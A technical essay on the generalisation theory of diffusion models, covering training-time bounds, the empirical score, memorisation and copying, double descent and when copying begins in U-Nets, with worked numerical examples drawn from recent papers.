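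The bound does not tend to zero as training continues, because with step sizes c/(j + 1) the term for the randomness of SGD stays roughly proportional to c. Reducing c shrinks this term but slows learning, since about n^(-cq) of the original error in a pattern with eigenvalue q remains after n steps. If q and all constants except c are set to 1, reducing both the SGD term and the remaining error to 0.1 takes 10^10 steps, and reducing them to 0.01 takes 10^200.

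The analysis suggests multiplying the loss at noise level t by σ_t², which is also the weight that results from predicting the noise g. Strasman and colleagues trained models on butterfly photographs with the weights 1, σ_t, σ_t², σ_t³ and σ_t⁴. The weight σ_t² gave the best image quality, measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images. The weight σ_t⁴, which corresponds to the analysis by Han and colleagues, did worse.

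### Bounds measured during training

Uniform convergence pays for the worst network in the class, although training may never come near it. Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, replace the maximum over the class with quantities that we can measure during training. They start from an exact decomposition, which for one noise level reads

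score error of W̃ = [R̂(W̃) - Ĉ_t] + [Ĉ_t - C_t] + [R(W̃) - R̂(W̃)].

Here the empirical risk averages over all noise draws, and Ĉ_t is C_t computed with the n training points as the data distribution. The first bracket is the returned network's distance from the score of the noised training set. The second is at most zero on average, because there is less uncertainty about a clean point when it must be one of n points than when it can come from the whole distribution. The third is the generalisation gap of the returned network alone.

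Their first bound on this gap applies to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to the weights at every step. A step of size α moves the weights by α times the gradient g_j and adds noise of variance 2αs, where s is the temperature. Compare this with a process that receives only the noise and never sees the data. By the formula a²/(2v) for two Gaussians, step j adds α‖g_j‖²/(4s) to the divergence between the two. This sum takes the place of the logarithm of the number of networks. If the loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter v, then with probability at least 1 - η the gap, averaged over the algorithm's randomness, is at most of order

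(v/√n) √(Σ_j α‖g_j‖²/(4s) + log(3/η)).

The bound does not depend on the number of weights, but it depends strongly on the temperature s. If n = 8,192, α = 0.001, training runs for 100,000 steps and the squared gradient averages 0.01, the bound is about 0.55v for s = 10^(-4) and 550v for s = 10^(-10). Dupuis and colleagues tested these temperatures on a mixture of nine Gaussians in four dimensions. The predicted quantity was larger than the measured gap but correlated well with it, especially at low temperatures, where the bound is least useful.

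The second bound covers Adam, the optimiser that most practitioners use. After training a network, Dupuis and colleagues continue for another 5,000 steps and record the weights. They measure the distance between two sets of weights by the average difference between their losses on the training examples. The quantity E¹ is the total length of the shortest tree that connects all the recorded weights. If the loss is at most b, the gap is at most of order

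b √((log(1 + 4√n E¹/b) + 1 + I + log(1/η))/n),

where I measures how much the recorded weights reveal about the training data. I is hard to estimate, and the experiments leave it out. It can be infinite if the optimiser adds no noise of its own, because two successive sets of weights can reveal a gradient that only certain datasets could have produced.

The experiments used U-Nets on small collections of butterfly and flower photographs and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Dupuis and colleagues show the correlations in plots and describe them as very strong for the photographs and less consistent for MNIST. They also list the results of 16 runs on 1,020 flower photographs with different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples per step). From these figures we can calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the runs in the same order:

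| Quantity | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| E¹ | 0.95 |
| Positive magnitude, large scale | 0.94 |
| Batch size × average squared gradient | 0.86 |
| Positive magnitude, small scale | 0.74 |
| Batch size ÷ learning rate | 0.97 |

Positive magnitude is another measure of how spread out the recorded weights are. The last row, the ratio of batch size to learning rate, does not come from the theory. We know this ratio before training begins, and it predicts the order of the gaps at least as well as any measured quantity. All runs had 200,000 steps, so a run with batches of 128 went through the photographs about 25,000 times and one with batches of 4 about 800 times. The measured quantities may only reflect these settings. We would have to compare runs with the same ratio to find out whether they explain more.

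The correlation with E¹ is also much stronger than the theorem can explain. If we set b = 1 and η = 0.05 and ignore I and the constant in front, the bound rises only from 0.121 to 0.124 as E¹ goes from its smallest value, 454, to its largest, 1,005. The measured gap ranges from 0.048 to 0.128 over the 16 runs.

### Learning an unrolled denoiser

Mei and Wu prove that a ResNet can imitate an iterative denoising algorithm, but not that gradient descent finds the right weights. In *Unrolled Denoising Networks Provably Learn Optimal Bayesian Inference*, Karan, Shah and colleagues (2024) prove a learning result for a related network. They study compressed sensing, the task of recovering a vector from a small number of noisy linear measurements. Their network unrolls approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm with an Onsager reaction term like the one for Ising models.

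In high dimensions, every coordinate appears at each step of this iteration as its true value plus Gaussian noise, so the best function to apply is a one-dimensional denoiser. For ±1 coordinates, this denoiser is a tanh, as in the two-point example. Karan and colleagues prove that if the coordinates are independent, training the network layer by layer brings these functions close to the best ones, even though the distribution of the coordinates is not specified in advance.

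The network has an easier task than Mei and Wu's ResNet because the designer builds in the measurement matrix and the form of the iteration, leaving only functions of one variable to learn. For an Ising model, training would have to learn the couplings between coordinates, and no comparable proof appears to exist.

### When the data suffice but computation does not

*Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (Song, 2024) shows that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no theorem can replace the exact minimiser with an efficient algorithm for all data distributions. The hard distributions, called Gaussian pancakes, are standard Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, along which the data lie in thin, evenly spaced layers.

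Searching a fine grid of directions finds the hidden direction from polynomially many examples, but the grid has exponentially many points. The score equals -z plus a function of one variable along the hidden direction, so a small network can approximate it. Theorems about the empirical risk minimiser therefore guarantee an accurate score from polynomially many examples.

If we could learn this score efficiently, we could also test for the layers efficiently. For standard Gaussian data the score is -z at every noise level, so we could estimate the score, add z and check whether the result is close to zero. Researchers have shown that an efficient test would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

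This limits what the PL condition can guarantee. SGD with polynomially many examples runs in polynomial time, so for Gaussian pancakes either the condition fails along the run or the factor Hν²/μ² grows faster than any polynomial in the dimension. The result concerns specially constructed distributions, and there is no evidence that photographs contain such hidden structure.

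## Memorisation and what the bounds leave unexplained

A network with enough weights can reach a training loss far below that of the true score by reproducing the training examples. Uniform convergence can give a small bound only for a class of networks that excludes this solution. Networks used in practice are large enough to approximate this solution, yet they usually generate new images.

### The score of the training set

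Training with fresh noise at every step in effect minimises the empirical risk averaged over all noise draws,

R̄(f) = (1/(nd)) Σ_i E‖f(λ_t x_i + σ_t g) + g/σ_t‖².

This is the population risk for a different data distribution, one that gives each training point probability 1/n. Tweedie's formula and the loss identity hold for any distribution, so they give the unrestricted minimiser at once:

ŝ_t(z) = (λ_t m̂_t(z) - z)/σ_t², with m̂_t(z) = Σ_i w_i(z) x_i.

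By Bayes' rule, the weight w_i(z) is proportional to exp(-‖z - λ_t x_i‖²/(2σ_t²)), and the weights sum to 1. The function ŝ_t, called the empirical score, is the score of a mixture of n Gaussians with centres λ_t x_i and variance σ_t². A sampler that uses ŝ_t passes through noised versions of the training set and ends with a training point plus a little noise.

Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trace this copying to the exponential form of the weights. Suppose z is a noised version of x_1, and x_2 is another training point at distance D from x_1. The log-ratio log(w_1/w_2) has mean λ_t²D²/(2σ_t²) and standard deviation λ_t D/σ_t. For data with 100 independent ±1 coordinates at the middle noise level, σ_t² = 1/2, the mean is about 100 and the standard deviation about 14, so practically all the weight falls on x_1.

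Between two training points, the weight shifts abruptly from one to the other. At the midpoint, the slope of m̂_t is λ_t D²/(4σ_t²), about 71 in this example, while the slope of the true denoiser never exceeds 1.41. Trained networks tend to be smoother than the empirical score. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers mixed two noised training images, ran the sampler from the mixture, and got an image in between rather than a copy of either.

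The empirical score approaches the true score only when many training points could plausibly have produced the same noised point. For d independent ±1 coordinates at the middle noise level, Shannon's coding theory implies that this transition occurs at n ≈ e^(0.34d) training points, or about 4 × 10^14 for d = 100.

### The gap of the copying solution

With far fewer examples than that, ŝ_t has a training loss R̄ close to zero, because m̂_t recovers the clean training point from almost every noised copy. Now let z come from a new data point x, and let x_* be the training point that receives the weight. The loss at z is

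(1/d)‖ŝ_t(z) + g/σ_t‖² = (λ_t²/σ_t⁴) · ‖x_* - x‖²/d.

In high dimensions x_* and x are nearly orthogonal, so for ±1 coordinates the copying solution has a population risk of about 2λ_t²/σ_t⁴. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the risk is this value times the average variance per coordinate when n and d grow in proportion. At the middle noise level, the risk for ±1 coordinates is 4, so the copying solution does worse on new data than a network that outputs zero everywhere, which has a risk of 2.

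Clipping does not help, because the denoiser m̂_t is an average of data points and so already lies inside the ball onto which Mei and Wu project. Their operator therefore leaves ŝ_t unchanged.

If a class contains a close approximation to ŝ_t for every training set, no valid uniform bound for that class can be much below 2λ_t²/σ_t⁴, which is half the bound that clipping alone guarantees. So a uniform bound below the gap of ŝ_t proves that no network in the class can reproduce the empirical score. With C = 1, Mei and Wu's bound for the five-block class with d = 100 falls below this gap at a few tens of millions of examples. (At that n, the nearest training point already resembles the new point somewhat, so the gap is closer to λ_t²/σ_t⁴ than to twice that.) The bound for the CIFAR-10 network was vacuous, so this argument does not rule out that the network can reproduce the empirical score.

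### One noise draw or thousands

With one fixed noise vector per example, as in Mei and Wu's theorem, a rich function class can fit all n targets exactly. But those targets only weakly constrain the function around each training point, so the fitted function need not resemble ŝ_t.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, connect the two cases by giving each example m fixed noise vectors. Their theory covers random-feature models, in which the first layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the output layer. A model with p features has pd trainable weights and must match nmd target numbers, so its training loss reaches zero when p is about nm.

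For m = 1, the model behaves as in ordinary regression. The test loss peaks where the training loss reaches zero, then falls again as the model grows. This pattern is called double descent, and such harmless overfitting is called benign. For large m, the test loss starts to rise much earlier, when p is about n. After peaking, it settles on a plateau above its earlier minimum because larger models approach the empirical score.

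Urfin and colleagues estimate that training with the standard recipe of Ho and colleagues uses each CIFAR-10 image about 2,000 times, each time with new noise. This moves the peak to very large models and leaves practical ones on the rising part of the curve. They saw a similar pattern in U-Nets of 29,000 to 240 million parameters, trained on 512 to 8,192 small greyscale photographs of faces. Large models still gave the best results when suitably regularised, with a weight penalty in the theory and early stopping in the U-Nets.

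Mei and Wu's uniform bound is the same for both kinds of training, so it cannot show that overfitting leads to different functions in the two cases.

### Can a network overfit and still have an accurate score?

At a single noise level, a score function can have a large generalisation gap and still be accurate. Suppose there are 10,000 training points, each with 100 independent ±1 coordinates, at the middle noise level. Some region around these points contains 99 per cent of their noised copies but fewer than one in 10,000 noised copies of new points. Let f equal the empirical score inside this region and the true score outside it. Its training loss R̄ is below 0.1, compared with 0.90 for the true score, so its generalisation gap is at least 0.8, but its score error is below 0.001.

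The two requirements conflict when they must hold at every noise level, as Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) prove for any architecture in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*. A network that stays close to ŝ_t at every noise level gives a sampler whose output is close to the noised training set, while one that stays close to s_t gives output close to p_δ. A sampler has only one output distribution, so a network can meet both requirements only if the noised training set is close to p_δ.

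The theorem requires

n ≥ (8√d σ_δ)^(-k/2),

where k is the intrinsic dimension of the data and δ is a small noise time that depends on the loss weighting. For d = k = 100 and δ = 10^(-5), this is 2 × 10^22 examples. Farghly and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting will not occur in most practical settings. For images the formula does not establish that. With d = 3,072 and the same δ, the bracket is about 2, so the theorem requires less than one example.

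It also rules out only very accurate scores. The limit on the score error, summed over all coordinates and integrated over noise levels, is 1/32, or 0.00001 per coordinate for a CIFAR-10 image. The experiments support the conclusion more directly. When Farghly and colleagues trained U-Nets on a subset of CIFAR-10 until the loss settled, small networks produced poor images, medium ones produced new images and large ones produced copies.

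### Does copying need a large network?

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the true score with the empirical score ŝ_t in two respects, one of which is the training loss. By the loss identity, the true score's excess training loss over ŝ_t is the mean squared distance between the two at noised training points. For mixtures of well-separated components, the paper proves that this excess is at least of order 1/σ_t² per coordinate at low noise, unless n is exponential in d. A good optimiser with a large enough network can therefore reduce the training loss substantially by moving from the true score towards the empirical score, which copies the training data.

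The other comparison concerns network size. For a density with smoothness β, the paper constructs ReLU networks that approximate each function with error ε, up to powers of 1/σ_t. Apart from logarithms, their numbers of weights are

- n for the empirical score;
- ε^(-d/(2β)) for the true score.

According to the abstract, a network must grow with n to imitate the empirical score, but the theorem only gives sizes that are sufficient. For random data, a counting argument shows that growth is also necessary. Running the sampler with a network that reproduces ŝ_t recovers the training set, so the weights must hold at least as much information as that set. A set of n random ±1 vectors in d dimensions contains about n(d - log₂ n) bits, so a network with 32-bit weights needs at least about n(d - log₂ n)/32 weights. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, that is roughly 27,000 weights.

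The true score needs a smaller network than copying the training data does only when n exceeds ε^(-d/(2β)). That threshold is the network size N from the bounds for smooth densities, which was 10^1536 for CIFAR-10 images at an error of 0.01. For photographs, copying the training images therefore takes a far smaller network in these constructions than representing the true score, unless the data have additional structure that makes the true score simple.

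The paper also tests whether a smaller network copies less, and reports small reductions. A diffusion transformer trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images produced copies 73.8 per cent of the time. Removing the 20 per cent of its attention heads that mattered least at low noise, then training it further, reduced this to 68.6 per cent. Removing heads at random reduced it slightly more, to 66.9 per cent, but with worse image quality.

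### When copying begins

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on the first 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 images of CIFAR-10. They counted a generated image as a copy if its similarity to any training image exceeded 0.6, measured with features from a network built to detect copied images. They took memorisation to begin at the step where the test loss separated from the training loss, and the share of copies rose steadily from then on.

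The number of steps before memorisation began was proportional to the number of training images and inversely proportional to the batch size, so memorisation began after training had visited each image about the same number of times, whatever the size of the dataset. At a fixed batch size, 16,384 images took about eight times as many steps as 2,048. Larger networks started to memorise sooner. A higher learning rate did not bring the onset forward in proportion.

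Bonnaire et al. (2025) and Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) had independently found the linear growth with dataset size. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) describes training as a race between memorisation and generalisation.

We can expect linear growth because each example contributes 1/n of the average loss, and so 1/n of its gradient. The gradient for features that many images share does not shrink as n grows, but the gradient for a correction that helps with only one image is of order 1/n, so the correction takes time of order n to learn. The same reasoning suggests that a model should start memorising an image about a hundred times sooner if the image appears a hundred times in the dataset. Zhou and colleagues note that the images large models copy are typically either duplicates or far from all other training images.

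### Overfitting before copying in very wide networks

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues work this out for the kernel description of very wide networks (the lazy regime). They take n and d to be large and comparable, and fit a separate model at each noise level. The model passes through three stages.

For training times of order d, the score network is almost linear in z on new data. It learns the covariance of the training set, starting with the directions of largest variance, and its population risk reaches a minimum.

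After that, corrections appear that act only near individual training points. Suppose that near x_i the model computes -z/σ_t² + b_i. Since z = λ_t x_i + σ_t g, the loss there is

(1/d)‖b_i - λ_t x_i/σ_t²‖²,

in which the noise has cancelled. Setting b_i = λ_t x_i/σ_t² makes the training loss zero. These corrections develop over a time of order n. Away from the training points they vanish and leave -z/σ_t², which would be the right score if every data point were zero. For data with unit variance, the population risk is then λ_t²/σ_t⁴. What the model had learned about the covariance no longer affects its output on new data.

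Only after a training time longer than any power of d does the model reach the empirical score. At a new point, ŝ_t includes the correction that belongs to the nearest training point. This correction has nothing to do with the new clean point, and the population risk doubles. (To prove that the risk converges to this value, Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues project the denoiser onto a bounded set, much as Mei and Wu do. Without the projection, the risk can diverge.)

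In this theory, overfitting begins at a time of order n, and copying begins far later. Marion and Wu's U-Nets started to copy once the two losses had separated, even though their ratios of n to d, from 0.7 to 5.3, also fall within the theory's range. The difference probably comes from the networks. When n is comparable to d, a lazy model can generate only approximately Gaussian data, whatever it trains on, so the theory cannot account for U-Nets that generate recognisable pictures.

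It provides clean examples of scores that do well on one measure of success and poorly on another. The table gives values at the middle noise level for many independent ±1 coordinates, and describes what a sampler would generate if it used the same type of score at every level.

| Score | Training loss | Population risk | Score error | Generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | New points from the true distribution |
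| Best linear score, -z | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | New points from a Gaussian |
| -z/σ_t² with local corrections | 0 | 2.00 | 1.10 | Faint noise around the origin |
| Empirical score | 0 | 4.00 | 3.10 | Copies of training points |

### Score error, novelty and fidelity

Marion and Wu call a model's output novel if it does not copy the training data, and use "fidelity" to mean its quality and its agreement with the true distribution. Output can have either property without the other, since pure noise is perfectly novel and copies of the training data have high fidelity.

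A small enough score error ensures both fidelity and novelty. If the output distribution is within total variation distance ε of p_δ, and new data would resemble a training image with probability q, the sampler's output resembles one with probability at most q + ε. But a sampler can have perfect novelty with a large score error, as the third row of the table shows. Fidelity does not follow the score error exactly either. In a Gaussian example, Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues found that the training schedule with the lowest score error gave a slightly larger KL divergence than another schedule when sampling ended early.

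Standard measures of image quality do not separate fidelity from novelty either. Marion and Wu computed the Fréchet Inception Distance and a sliced Wasserstein distance from the generated images to the training images, and again to the test images. The two results stayed almost equal throughout training, even as the networks went from new images to copies. By the triangle inequality they had to:

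|dist(generated, training) - dist(generated, test)| ≤ dist(training, test).

The right-hand side is small because both sets come from the same distribution, and it stays small for a few thousand images because these measures are coarse. A sliced distance compares one-dimensional projections, and 2,000 points cover a line well even though they are sparse in 3,072 dimensions. A generator that outputs only training images scores about as well as the training set.

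In a typical run, the distances for both sets of images also fell, rose and fell again while the training loss was already low, which no theory had predicted. Marion and Wu tested whether the network was learning different noise levels at different speeds and found no meaningful pattern. Similar experiments on ImageNet did not show the effect.

The denoising loss is more informative about memorisation. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, compared this loss on training and validation images for well-known image models. The relative gap grew with training time and model size and was larger for smaller datasets. The gap was concentrated at intermediate noise levels, where the validation loss began to rise with long training. At high noise all training points have similar weights, so the model's estimate is close to their average for any input. At low noise the input already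 reveals most of the clean image.

A generalisation gap in the loss can exist without verbatim copies. Kaiser and Kollmann found that, as training went on, the model's predictions of the clean image during sampling moved closer to the training images relative to the validation images, while their similarity to the validation images did not fall. The gap is therefore evidence that a model behaves differently on its training data, but it is not enough to determine whether the samples are copies or how good they are.

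### Do capacity arguments explain practical success?

Marion and Wu think that convergence-rate theorems, such as those of Oko and colleagues, are unlikely to explain why diffusion models work in practice. They argue that differences between training and test distances do not measure fidelity, and that, because standard networks can memorise, a theorem about the empirical risk minimiser describes a network that nobody wants. They think the question of why large models rarely copy is largely answered, since training ends before copying begins. The remaining question, in their view, is what a network learns before that point.

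The argument for the rates is that they prove learning beyond the training set. For data on a surface of dimension k = 10 with smoothness β = 2, the Wasserstein distance between n training points and the true distribution shrinks like n^(-1/k), while the best rate for diffusion models is n^(-(β+1)/(k+2β)). With 50,000 examples and all constants set to 1, these are 0.34 and 0.10, so a generator that achieved 0.10 could not be copying. The gap is even larger in total variation, because the distance between copies and the true distribution is close to 1 at a small cut-off time.

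Marion and Wu's first reason is therefore a weak objection to the theorems, which bound the distance to the true distribution rather than the difference between two measured distances. In principle, the rates separate learning from copying. But with the constants and powers of d that the proofs produce, the bounds are no smaller than their trivial values for any realistic image dataset.

Their second reason is stronger. Uncompressed, 2,048 CIFAR-10 images take up 50 million bits, as much as 1.6 million 32-bit weights, and 16,384 images take up as much as 12.6 million weights. Most of the U-Nets in the experiments had room for their entire training set, and they did learn to copy. The networks prescribed in the theorems are too small to do this. For k = 10, β = 2 and 50,000 examples, the prescribed size n^(k/(k+2β)) is about 2,300 weights, or 1.5 bits per image. Practitioners use networks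 more than a thousand times larger.

The effect of model size also counts against capacity as the main explanation. If estimation error were proportional to the number of weights, a network of 201 million parameters would be much worse than one of 3 million. Marion and Wu found that larger networks reached better fidelity before memorisation set in, and Urfin and colleagues found the same advantage for large networks with early stopping. Capacity determines the outcome of very long training, but whether the networks in these experiments reached that outcome depended on how long they were trained.

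I would not go as far as calling the question of copying largely answered.

The experiments cover at most 16,384 small images and one family of architectures, and Marion and Wu call the extension to large datasets a conjecture. Large models do reproduce some of their training images.

The objection does not affect the lower bounds from the theory of rates, because they apply to every method. Even a large U-Net with early stopping cannot learn an arbitrary smooth density in 3,072 dimensions from 50,000 examples. If U-Nets generate faithful new photographs from datasets of this size, photographs must have structure that arbitrary smooth densities lack, and one candidate is a low intrinsic dimension. Marion and Wu list the geometry of the data among the open questions.

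Early stopping explains why generated images are novel, but a network stopped early could still produce poor ones. Explaining fidelity would require a bound on the score error of the networks that training reaches before memorisation begins. Uniform convergence could in principle supply this bound if someone could describe a class that contains those networks and excludes the empirical score. The number of weights cannot define such a class, because a U-Net has the same number before and after it memorises. The algorithm-dependent bounds of Dupuis and colleagues follow a network through training, but they bound its generalisation gap, and a network with a small gap can still be far from the true score.
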